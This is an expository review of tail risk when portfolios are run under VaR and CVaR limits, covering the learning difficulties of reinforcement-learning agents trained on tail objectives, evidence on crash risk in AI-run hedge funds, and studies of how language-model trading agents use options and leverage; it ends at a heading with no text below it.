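Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out how an investor behaves under a Value-at-Risk (VaR) limit, which caps the probability of ending below a chosen floor. The investor insures against moderate losses but leaves the worst outcomes uninsured, up to exactly the permitted probability, because those outcomes cost the most to insure and the limit doesn't depend on how far below the floor the investor ends up.

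The table shows this in an invented market with an interest rate of zero. An investor with $100 and logarithmic utility buys contracts that each pay out in one outcome. The last three columns give the investor's final wealth. The VaR limit allows at most a 5% chance of ending below $90. The expected-loss limit instead requires that insuring the whole shortfall below $90 cost no more than $5 at market prices.

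| Outcome | Probability | Price of $1 paid only then | No limit | VaR limit | Expected-loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe crash | 4% | $0.12 | $33.30 | $31.10 | $48.30 |
| Moderate fall | 16% | $0.24 | $66.70 | $90.00 | $90.00 |
| Ordinary year | 80% | $0.64 | $125.00 | $116.70 | $113.40 |

To meet the VaR limit, the investor spends $5.60 more on the moderate fall and has less left for the other two outcomes, so the severe crash does more damage than it would with no limit. The expected-loss limit reduces that damage but lowers average final wealth further, to $107.10, compared with $109.00 under the VaR limit and $112.00 with no limit.

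In Basak and Shapiro's calculations, losses in the worst outcomes were only 1% to 10% larger under a VaR limit than with no limit, but they were often two to ten times as large as under an expected-loss limit. They also found that a VaR-limited investor sometimes gambles. If markets have done badly but the floor is still within reach, the investor holds more shares than an investor with no limit would.

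These results assume that prices move without sudden jumps. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* finds that the risk of jumps pushes a VaR-limited investor toward insuring every outcome, which reduces the problem. But an investor who underestimates the jumps will breach the limit.

### Training an agent on CVaR

Unlike VaR, conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR) averages the worst losses, so a larger crash always makes it worse. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, made it practical to optimise with the formula

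CVaR = the minimum over a of { a + E[max(L − a, 0)] / (1 − β) }.

L is the loss, β is the confidence level, such as 95%, and a is a trial threshold. The threshold that gives the minimum is the VaR. Suppose that in 20 simulated months the two largest losses are 10% and 6%, and no other loss exceeds 2%. With β at 90% and a at 6%, the formula gives 6% + (10% − 6%) / (20 × 0.1), or 8%, the average loss in the two worst months. With a at 10%, it gives 10%, which is too high.

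A training program can therefore adjust the portfolio and the threshold together. For an ordinary portfolio of shares, this search has no false minima where it could get stuck, while VaR calculated from scenarios can have many. That guarantee doesn't hold for a neural network policy, but the formula still provides a usable training signal.

One way developers use CVaR in RL is to subtract a penalty, λ × CVaR, from the reward. *FR-LUX* (2025) does this for a portfolio agent, using the formula above. The developer has to choose λ in advance and can't be sure that the resulting tail loss will be acceptable.

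Alternatively, the developer can set a limit on CVaR and let the program raise λ until the agent meets it. *Dynamic Portfolio Optimization under CVaR Constraints* (2026) finds the right λ by repeated trial and reports that the limit mainly changed the worst outcomes instead of shrinking gains and losses alike. *Multi periods mean-DCVaR optimization* (2026) trained neural networks that met a similar limit in every configuration tested.

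A penalty on CVaR and a limit on it can lead to different positions. An investor with logarithmic utility should commit about a quarter of their capital to the strategy that earns 0.45% in 99% of months and loses 40% in the rest. If all the capital is invested, the CVaR at 95% is about 7.6%. Expected profit and CVaR both grow in proportion to the position, so an agent trained with a penalty invests everything if the penalty weight λ is below about 0.006 and nothing if it is above. A CVaR limit of 2% would allow a position of about 26%, which is close to the right one.

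The agent can also learn the whole distribution of returns. A standard RL agent often predicts the average future reward of an action, but the hedging agent that Chen and colleagues trained predicted 99 percentiles of the future reward. It then chose the action with the highest total across the lowest five percentiles. The researchers trained two predictors and used the lower value at each percentile, because a predictor can easily be too optimistic about outcomes that were rare in training.

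The confidence level matters in all these designs, since François and colleagues' hedging network stopped hedging when its CVaR reward counted the worst 50% of outcomes or more.

### Why the tail is hard to learn from

An agent trained on CVaR at 95% learns from only one episode in 20. The training algorithm in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (Zhang and Godin, 2026) compensates by simulating 20 times as many price paths for each policy update at 95%, and 100 times as many at 99%. This takes more computation but is possible in a simulator. A developer who trains on real history can't produce more crashes this way.

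The agent can also fail to learn from its own successes. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) calls this "blindness to success" and demonstrates it in a maze. The short route to the goal passes a zone that has a guard in 20% of episodes, and the guard deducts 32 points on average. The long route avoids the guard and has the better CVaR. During training with a standard CVaR method, the agent took the long route in up to half of the episodes, but the method learned only from the worst 5%, which never included them. In most updates, the worst episodes all scored −32, which gave the agent no indication of how to improve.

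Larger batches of episodes don't solve the problem of agents getting stuck. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if the lowest 25% of episodes all have the same score, an agent trained on the worst 5% of each batch of 400 episodes has less than a one in ten million chance of getting unstuck within a million updates. A trading agent that has learned to hold only cash could get stuck the same way, since all its episodes would return zero.

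The proposed solution starts by learning from all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst ones. It also deliberately samples more episodes with dangerous conditions. Both parts were necessary in the maze. In a driving simulation, where the car ahead braked hard in only 0.2% of its moves, the combined method cut the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the other agents. The standard CVaR agent had a worse CVaR than an agent that ignored risk.

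A CVaR plan may also stop looking sensible partway through. Suppose an agent minimises the CVaR of its annual result, and by June it has gained so much that even a terrible second half couldn't put the year among the worst 5%. Its objective then gives it no reason to avoid losses for the rest of the year. An investor who cared about the second half would want to change the plan.

An agent trained to reduce CVaR, the average loss in the worst cases, over a whole trading period can still face rising risk as the period nears its end. Developers can avoid this by applying CVaR at every step to the risk that remains. Zhang and Godin compared the two approaches for a trader who had sold a one-year call option on a basket of four US bank shares and hedged it daily. The agent trained on CVaR for the whole year had the lower risk at expiry, but its remaining risk rose as expiry approached. The step-by-step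 agent had lower risk over shorter horizons, and its risk fell steadily. Its training objective is also more pessimistic, because it is based on the worst cases that could follow the worst cases at the previous step. Without special adjustments, its training was unstable or failed.

### When the data contain no crash

None of these methods helps if the agent trains on a history without crashes. The table compares the example strategy's true risk with the risk an agent would estimate from sixty good months. It also shows the largest position the agent could take under a monthly CVaR limit of 5% of capital.

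| | True odds | Estimate from a crash-free history |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly excess return | 0% | 1% |
| CVaR at 95% | 21% | 1% |
| Largest position within the limit | 24% of capital | 470% of capital |
| Actual loss in a crash at that position | 24% of capital | More than 460% of capital |

At the true odds, any CVaR penalty would keep the agent out of the strategy, because the strategy has no expected profit to offset the penalty. With the crash-free data, the agent invests as much as it can unless λ is above about 0.94, which weights a reduction in CVaR almost as heavily as an equal gain in average profit. A penalty that high would also rule out many sound investments.

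CVaR adds almost nothing to the standard deviation when the record contains no crash. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that if returns follow a bell curve, the portfolio with the lowest CVaR for a required average return also has the lowest standard deviation. The example strategy's crash-free record looks like a bell curve, so CVaR calculated from it shows no sign of the crash.

Even a record with one crash gives a poor estimate. CVaR here averages the worst 5% of sixty months, which is only three months, so one crash raises the estimate to about 34%. A single month therefore determines whether the strategy looks like one of the safest available or one of the most dangerous.

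### The options market-maker study

In the strongest recent test on real data, Chen and colleagues trained an agent to hedge a market maker's options. A market maker buys and sells options for clients and bears the risk their orders create. The agent started each 40-day episode with three S&P 500 options, received new ones at random and traded the index once a day to offset the risk. It observed only the index level and the delta of its options. The researchers trained it on data from 1996 to 2017, which includes the 2008 crash, and tested it on data from January 2018 to August 2023.

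Over five training runs, the agent reduced CVaR at 95% by an average of 3.1% compared with delta hedging. The reduction was 8.9% in volatile falling markets and 4.4% in calmer falling ones. In rising markets, the agent increased the tail loss by 9.9% when they were volatile and 7.4% when they were calm. It gave up an average of 0.65 points of profit per episode, while its tail loss shrank by 2.5 points. Chen and colleagues call the lost profit an insurance premium, and the agent's positions resembled modest crash insurance.

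The result could still be luck. All five runs improved on delta hedging, but they shared one test history with overlapping episodes. The researchers allowed for this by resampling the history in blocks of 63 trading days, which gave a 95% confidence interval of −2.1 to +8.1 points for the improvement. The best of six simple rules tuned on the training data also improved CVaR, though by less (1.3 points), and slightly raised average profit.

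The training market clearly affected tail losses. The table shows three runs of each version, and a negative number means a smaller tail loss than with delta hedging.

| Training market | Change in tail loss |
|---|---|
| Historical prices and real option quotes | −3.3% |
| Historical prices, with options valued by Black–Scholes | −1.9% |
| Simulated prices with changing volatility | −1.1% |
| Simulated prices with constant volatility | +1.0% |

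All four versions had the same CVaR objective, so the objective alone didn't provide the protection. The agent also needed training data in which markets fell as they do in reality.

Agents trained on VaR at 95% improved that measure by only 1.0% but also improved CVaR by 1.9 points. The problem Basak and Shapiro describe didn't appear here. But these agents could trade only the index, so they couldn't sell options that pay out in a crash, which would be the most direct way to exploit a VaR objective.

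In *Autonomous AI Agents for Option Hedging*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) aimed to reduce how often a hedge falls short rather than the average size of the worst losses. They tested hedges for options on two US funds in early 2020, during the Covid crash, and in the calmer second quarter of 2025. One of their agents fell short less often in most tests, and its tail results improved most clearly under stress. But its reward in practice was based on the size of the hedging error, so the study doesn't show what an agent would do if its reward depended only on how often losses occurred.

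### What portfolio agents give up

Protection against tail losses normally costs money. Vittori, Trapletti and Restelli (2020) showed this in *Option Hedging with Risk Averse Reinforcement Learning*, using a textbook simulated market, though they penalized volatility rather than CVaR. Agents with a weak penalty spent less on trading but had more volatile results. Agents with a strong penalty came close to delta hedging, which cost about 9% of the option's price on average.

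Studies on real portfolios often report that limiting tail losses does not reduce returns. *Portfolio Optimization under Recursive Utility via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared an agent that penalises bad outcomes with one that maximises return. The cautious agent had a smaller maximum drawdown (10.4% against 12.3%) and a higher average return (8.2% against −6.5%). This may be because the test period suited the cautious agent, and the researchers ran only one trial per data split.

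In *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning*, Gelissen and Yuan (2026) trained agents to invest in US and Chinese shares and gold, with a penalty on the CVaR of each month's loss. They added paths simulated from a statistical model of how the assets fall together. This gives the agents more joint losses to learn from than history alone, but how realistic those losses are depends on the model. In a 22-month test, a combination of ten trained policies grew by 34.1% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 2.31, better than six other portfolio methods. But the example strategy has an 80% chance of getting through a test that long without a crash.

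A CVaR penalty can also look like a waste of money if the test period has no severe crash. This happened when Wang and colleagues removed the penalty from their agent for sold straddles.

### Stress scenarios and worst-case objectives

If the history contains no crash, the developer can add one. Greenberg and colleagues' method samples dangerous conditions more often so that the agent sees enough examples, then reweights them so that it doesn't overestimate their frequency. The developer must still decide which crashes are possible, how large they are and how often they happen.

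A wrong guess about crashes can lead to large losses or missed profits. Suppose a developer adds crashes to the example strategy's history at the correct rate of 1% of months, but assumes a loss of 30%. The estimated CVaR rises from about 1% to 6.9%. Under the 5% limit, the agent can then invest 72% of its capital, and it loses 71% in the real crash, though this is still far better than the result of the leveraged position it would otherwise take. If the developer instead assumes crashes that are too severe or too frequent, the agent turns down profitable trades.

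A robust objective scores each policy by its worst expected result over a range of possible markets, so the developer doesn't have to rely on one estimate. CVaR is a robust objective, as Greenberg and colleagues note. At 95%, it equals the highest average loss an opponent could cause by multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to 20. For the example strategy, the opponent raises the chance of a crash from 1% to 20%. But if a crash has zero probability in the historical data, multiplying by 20 still gives zero.

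The range must therefore include outcomes that never happened. One approach considers every distribution that has the measured average and standard deviation, and *Conditional value-at-risk under reward-penalty mechanism with applications to robust portfolio management* (2026) extends earlier formulas for the worst case. In the simplest version, with average return μ and standard deviation σ, the highest possible CVaR at 95% is

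σ × √19 − μ.

For a crash-free record of the example strategy, this gives 3.4%, a more cautious estimate than 1% but far below the true 21%. For a share fund with an average monthly excess return of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 4.5%, it gives 19%. An agent using this objective would therefore be very cautious about ordinary shares and still rate the example strategy as much safer.

### Position limits and bought insurance

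A hard limit on position size works without an estimate of the chance of a crash. An agent that can put at most 10% of its capital into the example strategy can lose at most about 10% in a crash, however misleading its training data. But the limit reduces profit when the premium is good. If the strategy that loses 40% in 1% of months pays 0.60% in the others, an investor with logarithmic utility could grow their wealth by 0.088% a month with the best position, but only 0.019% with a 10% limit.

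The limit has to apply to possible losses and not just to the money invested, since the loss on a sold put can be many times the premium. A useful limit would cap the total loss across all positions if the market fell by, say, 40% overnight, so that the agent can't get around the limit by spreading the same risk across many small trades.

Buying insurance also caps the loss, and its price can reflect a risk that is absent from the historical data. Suppose an investor puts all their capital into the example strategy and buys a contract that covers any monthly loss beyond 20%. The contract would pay out 79% of capital in a crash, so its fair price is 0.79% a month. This reduces the average profit in ordinary months from 1% to 0.21%. If the insurer charges one and a half times the fair price, the investor loses almost 0.2% in an average ordinary month. An agent judged on returns after insurance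 would then avoid the strategy even if its data contained no crash.

Insuring against crashes depends on finding an insurer who prices the risk properly and a contract that covers the loss that occurs. Jurek's currency portfolio, for instance, lost nearly 35% in 2008 despite its options. The developer also has to require the agent to buy the insurance, since an agent trained on a history without crashes would learn only that insurance costs money and would not buy it.

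## Do funds run by machine learning carry more tail risk?

No study so far seems to have shown that funds run by machine learning carry more tail risk. AI hedge funds as a group were roughly flat in March 2020, during the Covid crash, which is slight evidence that they don't. But most of the research compares average returns or Sharpe ratios, which a fund can raise by selling crash insurance. It is also hard to establish which funds use machine learning.

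### Finding the funds

A fund that advertises AI may use very little of it. In March 2024 the SEC settled cases against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about their use of AI. Delphia had said that its AI used clients' data to help pick investments, a capability it didn't have. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Together they paid $400,000 in penalties, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

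Managers have a commercial reason to use the AI label. According to the data company Preqin, AI can help a manager stand out and appeal to investors when money is hard to raise (Pai, 2020, *Hedge funds using artificial intelligence/machine have more than doubled since 2016*).

To identify funds that use AI to invest, Leung, Wong and Lu (2025), in *Implications of AI Usage for Financial Stability*, searched the prospectuses of 87,090 share funds for words such as "machine learning" and found them in 16,529. They then had one language model read each prospectus and a second check its answers. Only 4,827 of the funds said they used AI to make investment decisions. The others mentioned it for different reasons, such as owning shares in AI companies, so a keyword search alone would have misclassified about seven in ten of the funds it found. The method still depends on the prospectuses being accurate.

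Guo and Shi (2021), in *The Impact of AI Talents on Hedge Fund Performance*, instead searched employees' LinkedIn profiles for AI skills. They counted a firm with more than 50 employees as an AI firm if at least three of them had such skills. This method can find firms that don't say they use AI, but it doesn't show which of a firm's funds the specialists work on, or whether they influence the trading.

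*The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) combines regulatory filings, job advertisements and funds' descriptions of their strategies. It counts a hedge fund as AI-driven only if the fund's description names AI techniques for prediction and trading signals. Such funds are still rare. They made up about 2.7% of the sample in 2023 and managed about $12 billion in 2024, according to NBER's summary of the paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026).

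Putting funds in the wrong group makes real differences between the groups look smaller. If half of the funds in an AI group trade like everyone else, any extra loss that AI causes in a crash will appear half as large in the group's average.

### Better averages

Several studies find that AI hedge funds have earned more than others. Grobys, Kolari and Niang (2022), in *Man versus machine*, sorted hedge funds into four groups by their level of automation. Buying the most automated group and betting against the group with the most human involvement would have earned at least 0.5% a month. *Generative AI and Asset Management* compares changes in returns at hedge funds that adopted generative AI with changes at those that didn't. The adopters earned 2% to 4% more a year after adjusting for risk, while other kinds of fund saw no such gain. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so the adopters'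 records are still short.

These main results are averages, so they would look the same whether the extra return came from better forecasts or from a premium for taking on crash risk that hadn't yet led to a loss.

Chen, Sialm and Xu also found an early advantage of about 0.5% a month, but after 2017 it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A slow decline fits growing competition better than a hidden crash, which would have erased the profits suddenly. The decline doesn't rule out crash risk, though, because the premium for selling S&P 500 options also shrank when more investors began to sell them.

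Guo and Shi did measure risk. After a firm hired AI specialists, its funds' risk-adjusted return rose by about 2.6% a year, their volatility fell slightly and their Sharpe ratio rose by about 0.1. Their exposure to the market didn't change significantly. Better risk management may well explain these improvements, but a fund that moved some of its money into the example strategy would show the same ones until the first crash.

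The same problem affects the case for investing in these funds. Preqin's *The Rise of the Machines* called AI funds the better investment over three years because they had a volatility of 3.20% and a Sharpe ratio of 1.96, compared with 3.87% and 1.40 for all hedge funds. Skewness and the largest drawdown would have revealed more about tail risk, though three calm years could make those look good too.

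### Funds that can only buy shares

Mutual funds and exchange-traded funds (ETFs) that use AI are easier to study than hedge funds, but most are a poor test of whether machine learning adds tail risk. Chen and Ren (2021), in *Do AI-Powered Mutual Funds Perform Better?*, found that AI-powered funds did better than funds run by people but no better than the market. According to Alpha Architect (2024), the study compared 15 AI funds with 300 that followed fixed quantitative rules and 611 run by human judgement. The AI funds' performance was statistically indistinguishable from the market's in 25 of 26 months. They saved on trading costs by replacing 31% of their holdings a year, compared with 72% for the human-run funds.

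The sample ran from November 2017 to December 2019, so it stopped just before the Covid crash. A fund using the example strategy would have a 77% chance of getting through 26 months without a crash. If 15 such funds had independent crash risks, the chance that all of them got through would be only 2%. If any crash would hit all 15 at once, the chance would still be 77%, so studying 15 funds would be no better than studying one.

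A longer sample would be of limited help, because a fund that only buys shares can't sell options or short other shares. CFA Institute notes that AI-powered ETFs are restricted to buying shares, and reports that three out of four did worse than the S&P 500. The best known, AIEQ, has also lagged the index notably, according to ESSEC Metalab. Such a fund can lose a great deal in a crash, but so can an index fund, and its investors should expect it. A model could still favour shares that behave as if their owners had sold a put, as some small-company shares have done. To detect that, a researcher would have to compare the fund's losses with the market's in each crash.

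### March 2020 and later shocks

Hedge funds have more freedom to take on hidden tail risk, so their crisis months are more informative. The Eurekahedge AI Hedge Fund Index tracks managers who use AI and machine learning in their trading. Hedgeweek (2020) initially reported that the index gained 3.45% in March 2020. Opalesque (2020) later reported gains of 0.27% for the month and 0.02% for the quarter. Eurekahedge's index for all hedge funds lost 4.77% in March, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Eurekahedge Hedge Fund Index was down 4.77% in March* (2020).

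If AI funds had mostly been selling crash insurance, their index should have lost heavily that month. It didn't, which is the best single piece of evidence against the suspicion, but the funds' strategies may explain part of the result. Chen, Sialm and Xu found that AI-driven hedge funds mostly follow macro strategies, which trade liquid instruments across many markets. HFR (2020), another data company, reported that its macro index gained 1.2% in the first quarter of 2020, while its index of all hedge funds lost 8.3%. The AI funds did slightly worse than the average macro fund.

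An index's average return can also hide a large loss at one fund. A Eurekahedge analyst warned in IR Magazine's *AI-led hedge funds struggle for performance* (2019) that the AI index had only about 30 members and was sensitive to outliers. If 30 equally weighted funds gained 0.27% on average, one of them could have lost 30% while the other 29 gained about 1.3% each. Losses that large did occur in March 2020, when the worst tenth of all hedge funds in HFR's data lost 30.0% on average and the best tenth gained 18.5%.

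Monthly figures for the AI index in 2022, August 2024 and April 2025 are hard to find. The August 2024 figure might show little, because US shares recovered within days. The nearest substitute is data on systematic funds, which trade by computer models, though many of those models don't use machine learning. HFR's index of systematic macro funds lost 0.65% in 2025, according to UBS (2025), but a yearly figure doesn't show what happened in April.

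Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds see worst drawdown since October as crowded trades unwind* (2026) describes losses in January 2026, and Hedgeweek's *Crowded AI trades hit hedge funds as quant and stockpickers cut risk* describes a second fall that summer. The March figure in the table comes from UBS (2026).

| Period | Funds | Return |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Eurekahedge AI index | +0.27% |
| March 2020 | Eurekahedge index of all hedge funds | −4.77% |
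| First two weeks of January 2026 | Quantitative funds focused on US shares | About −2.8% |
| March 2026 | HFR index of systematic macro funds | −1.42% |
| Late June to early July 2026 | Systematic hedge funds | About −3.1% |

The last figure follows from a drop in the funds' average gain for the year from 14.4% to 10.8%. investingLive's *Hedge funds suffer worst drawdown since 2022 as volatility hits markets* (2026) reports that systematic strategies made money in March 2026 while hedge funds overall lost money, so it may cover a different group of funds from HFR's index. None of these losses is close to a crash. They are consistent with crowding but don't suggest that systematic funds as a group were selling large amounts of crash insurance.

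### Do AI funds lose money together?

AI funds that have learned the same strategy could fail together, even if each is fairly safe on its own. But Chen, Sialm and Xu found that the returns of AI-driven funds were less correlated than those of other hedge funds, with an average correlation between two funds of 0.021 compared with 0.124. If an investor spread money equally over 20 funds, each with 10% volatility, the portfolio's volatility would be about 2.6% with AI-driven funds and 4.1% with the others.

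This finding may not be stable, because an earlier draft, *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (2025), reported that AI funds moved together more than other funds did.

Funds can also have a low average correlation and still crash together. Suppose two funds use the example strategy and always crash in the same month, but their returns in ordinary months are independent. Their correlation would be close to zero in a record without a crash, but 0.99 in a record that included crashes at their true frequency.

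Leung and colleagues examined trades instead of returns. They compared 2,698 AI-driven share funds with 2,374 similar funds from January 2022 to June 2024. When other AI-driven funds changed their total holding of an asset by 1%, an AI-driven fund changed its own holding by about 0.18% in the same direction, compared with 0.14% for the comparison funds. AI-driven funds traded slightly more alike, mainly when they used AI for the same purpose.

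How these funds behaved under stress depended on what they used AI for. In the months when the VIX was highest, funds that used AI to measure market sentiment cut their holdings of risky assets by about 11%, compared with 2% for funds without AI. Funds that used AI to estimate what assets were worth increased their risky holdings by about 2%. Because far more AI-driven funds used it to value assets (88%) than to measure sentiment (15%), the study gives little reason to fear that AI funds will all sell in a crisis.

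Buying under stress helps steady the market, but it can expose the fund to a crash, as it did with Lo's second invented fund. An increase of 2% is too small to show that these funds took on the same risk, and the stressed months came mostly from the interest-rate rises of 2022, not a sudden crash.

### Losses missing from the data

Hedge funds choose whether to report to the commercial databases that researchers use. A manager can wait until a new fund has done well and then submit its past returns too, so the early returns in the databases look better than those of a typical new fund. A failing fund can stop reporting.

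Suppose 100 funds use the example strategy and crash independently. After five years, about 55 are left. A database of only these survivors would show an average excess return of 1% a month and no crashes, although the true average is zero. Adding the records of the failed funds would not change this if those funds never reported their last month, because every return in the database would still come from a month without a crash.

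These gaps affect conventional funds too, so they distort the comparison only if AI funds fail more often or are less likely to report a final loss. Published returns aren't enough to tell whether either is true.

Classifying funds by their current descriptions can also bias the results. If a fund adopted AI after ten good years, those years would be counted in the AI group. Chen, Sialm and Xu reduced this problem by using year-by-year historical information for 2005 to 2024.

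### Forecasting models and reward-seeking agents

The theory about hidden tail risk concerns systems that choose positions to raise a score such as the Sharpe ratio. Most of the share funds that Leung and colleagues studied use AI to predict what assets are worth, and people may still make some of the decisions. A model trained to predict prices accurately isn't rewarded for steady returns. The fund's managers could restore that incentive by choosing the model with the best backtest, but studies that sort funds by their use of AI don't separate funds with that incentive from funds without it. Finding no extra tail risk in AI funds would therefore be weak evidence about an RL agent that is free to sell options.

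Chen, Sialm and Xu compared AI-driven funds with other funds run by the same firm, which removes many differences between managers, and found that the AI funds earned about 0.35% more a month. Researchers could better compare tail risk by repeating this analysis using only each fund's worst months and its returns during market crashes. They would also need the final returns of funds that closed, perhaps from administrators or regulators, because the managers may never have reported them.

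## What risks do language-model agents take when they trade?

Language-model agents have used high leverage largely regardless of market volatility. There is no good evidence yet that they learn to sell crash insurance to improve a score. Most of these agents only follow a prompt and were never trained on trading profit. A few researchers have trained models on market returns, which gives those models the same incentive problems as other RL agents.

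### Models that can trade options

*LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three option-trading tasks, using market data from 2025. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and six open-weight models. In the first task, the models traded same-day-expiry options on an S&P 500 fund over 102 trading days. In the second, they traded options on single companies around 95 earnings announcements. In the third, they held a fixed number of shares for the year and either sold options for income or bought them for protection.

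In the two short tasks, the models mostly bought options. An option loses value as its expiry approaches if nothing else changes, so buyers lose money and sellers gain it. All eight models lost money to this time decay in both tasks, an average of $98 to $271 a day in the same-day task and $625 to $3,108 per earnings announcement in the other.

Option buyers can lose money even when the share price moves in their favor. Before Meta's results in April 2025, one model bought a call with a strike of $595 and a put with a strike of $510, which would pay off after a large move in either direction. The share price rose from $540 to $580 overnight. But the volatility priced into the options fell from 125% to about 57% once the results were out, and the position lost 19%.

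Across the two tasks, the models had 38 unusually large gains and 5 unusually large losses, but every model's median result was a loss. Selling volatility produces the reverse pattern, usually gaining but occasionally losing heavily. An investor could immediately see any problems in the models' records.

However, the rules steered the models toward buying. Most of the permitted strategies began with a purchase, and the earnings task banned selling an option without another position to cover it. In the same-day task, about 17% of trades in individual contracts opened with a sale, though some of these were probably one side of a spread, a pair of options that limits the possible loss. The sales made money about 60% of the time, compared with 35% for purchases, but roughly broke even in total. The worst sale lost about 17 times the premium received.

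The models sold options regularly only when instructed to. In the income version of the year-long task, they sold calls on shares they held, which is another way of selling crash insurance. On average, they earned 4.5 percentage points less than they would have by just holding the shares, and their maximum drawdown was 1.1 points smaller. A fixed rule that sold calls at every opportunity trailed holding the shares by 22 points, because all five investments rose that year and the rule gave up most of the gains. The models sold less than the rule did, so they showed no special tendency to seek premiums.

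Luo and colleagues also tested three of the models on the same-day task without letting them see their own portfolios. The models' mean maximum drawdown rose from 4.4% to 12.4%, even though they traded about half as often. Their average return also rose, by 2.4 points, so a developer choosing by average return would have picked the version with the larger drawdown. A few very large gains caused that rise, and the median change in return was negative for all three models. The changes in return were not statistically significant, and the test covered only 24 days per model.

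None of these variations changed the score the models were told to pursue. A more direct test would tell some agents that they will be judged on their Sharpe ratio over six months and others that they will be judged on their wealth after ten years. Both groups could sell options up to a normal margin limit. Even without training on market returns, models in the first group might sell more crash insurance, because finance texts describe how selling options inflates a Sharpe ratio.

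### Leverage in a deployed fleet

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, describe two fleets of agents run by their own company, DX Research Group (DXRG). Customers had created more than 500 agents in the newer fleet by August 2026. These agents trade perpetual futures, which are contracts that track an asset's price and never expire. The trader puts up a deposit for each position and chooses the leverage. At a leverage of 5, a $1,000 deposit controls a $5,000 position, so a 20% price move against the trader wipes out the deposit. The exchange liquidates the position, or forcibly closes it, shortly before that point.

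A careful trader would use less leverage in a more volatile market. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by the asset's volatility over the previous 24 hours, and the median leverage was 5x in every group. At that leverage, a 20% move against a position is roughly enough to wipe out its collateral. A move of that size was about 13 times the standard deviation of daily returns in the calmest group, but only 2.3 times in the most volatile one. Liquidation ended 0.7% of positions in the calmest group and 4.3% in the most volatile one.

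Of all positions, 3.2% ended in liquidation, and these caused 74% of gross losses. An option seller's losses are similarly concentrated, but these agents had no steady profits to hide the pattern. The median position lost 0.33%, and the fleet lost about $217,000 in its first seven weeks, most of it simulated money.

Much of the carelessness came from how customers had set up their agents. Each step up on a five-point risk setting raised leverage by about 0.4, and agents closely followed any leverage that customers specified in their instructions. Agents told to follow momentum and set to trade as often as possible held about 11% of the positions but accounted for 62% of the liquidations. Momentum agents set to trade less often had no liquidations in 411 positions. The results therefore reflect the combination of customer, settings and model more than any tendency of the model itself to take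 risks.

DXRG tried to reduce the risk by requiring the model to work out how far the price could move before liquidation. The agents stated this distance in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but took positions of the same size. When they stated it, 5.8% of positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% when they didn't. Barton and colleagues think the calculation accompanied more aggressive trades, so it probably didn't cause the extra losses.

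An automatic exit would have helped more. When the researchers recalculated the results with every position closing at a 2% loss or a 4% gain, the average position did 0.39 percentage points better, though the fleet would still not have been profitable. About 60% of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations.

Most of the accounts traded simulated money at live prices. The simulation ignored some trading costs and liquidated positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have, so it probably understated the danger. DXRG was also studying its own product, although it had little reason to invent results that made the product look bad.

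### Crowded trades and small contests

DXRG's earlier fleet provides evidence of crowding. For 21 days in February and March 2026, the same model, Qwen3-235B, ran 3,505 customer accounts that traded 12 memecoins (cryptocurrencies based on jokes or internet trends) with real money. At one point 1,544 accounts bought the same token within an hour, and in 3,878 episodes at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. The accounts' holdings also became more alike over the three weeks. Some overlap was inevitable with only 12 tokens to choose from, but buying on that scale within an hour suggests that many copies of one model can behave like a single large trader.

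Public contests use real money but very few accounts. In Alpha Arena, which the company nof1 started in 2025, six models each traded $10,000 on the exchange that DXRG's fleet later used. One account per model is far too few to separate skill or caution from luck. Barton and colleagues found that groups of agents with identical instructions ended up about $3,500 apart. In another comparison, shifting an agent's schedule by 15 minutes turned a gain of $21 into a loss of $88.

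Short contests are even less use for measuring tail risk, because the example strategy could easily win one before it crashed.

### Do models have a consistent attitude to risk?

A model that takes large risks in one task may do so in others. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this with six models and 100 people. The models and people steered a simulated drone, decided how urgently patients needed care and divided money among investments. They first rated how risky the situation was, then chose one of five actions, from very cautious to very bold. This let the researchers separate how much risk a model perceived from how much it accepted.

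All six models acted more cautiously as they perceived more risk. Five of them ranked in the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone but the most cautious with patients and money. The models differed less from one another than people did.

The DXRG agents, by contrast, didn't reduce their leverage when volatility rose, possibly because they were following customers' settings, while the models in the controlled study had to choose for themselves. That study measured willingness to take ordinary risks, so a model could look cautious in it and still overlook the risk of a rare, very large loss.

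A model with a consistent attitude can still make individual trades that are hard to predict. DXRG replayed each recorded market situation three times and required the models to trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of the situations, and two Qwen3.7 models did so in roughly 90% to 95%.

The amount a model is allowed to invest can matter as much as its attitude to risk. *TRUSTTRADE* (Li, Gonsalves and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 19 people trading Apple, Google and Nvidia shares in early 2024. Larger models that invested their full capital earned about 30% on average, with drawdowns of about 12%, while the people accepted lower returns for smaller drawdowns. When two models could invest only part of their capital, their average return fell from 29.6% to 12.5% and their drawdown from 12.1% to 5.0%. Return and drawdown shrank by almost the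 same proportion, so the drawdown fell because the models held less, not because they chose better trades. A test of three shares over one quarter is also too small to reveal tail risk.

### Does feedback about risk help?

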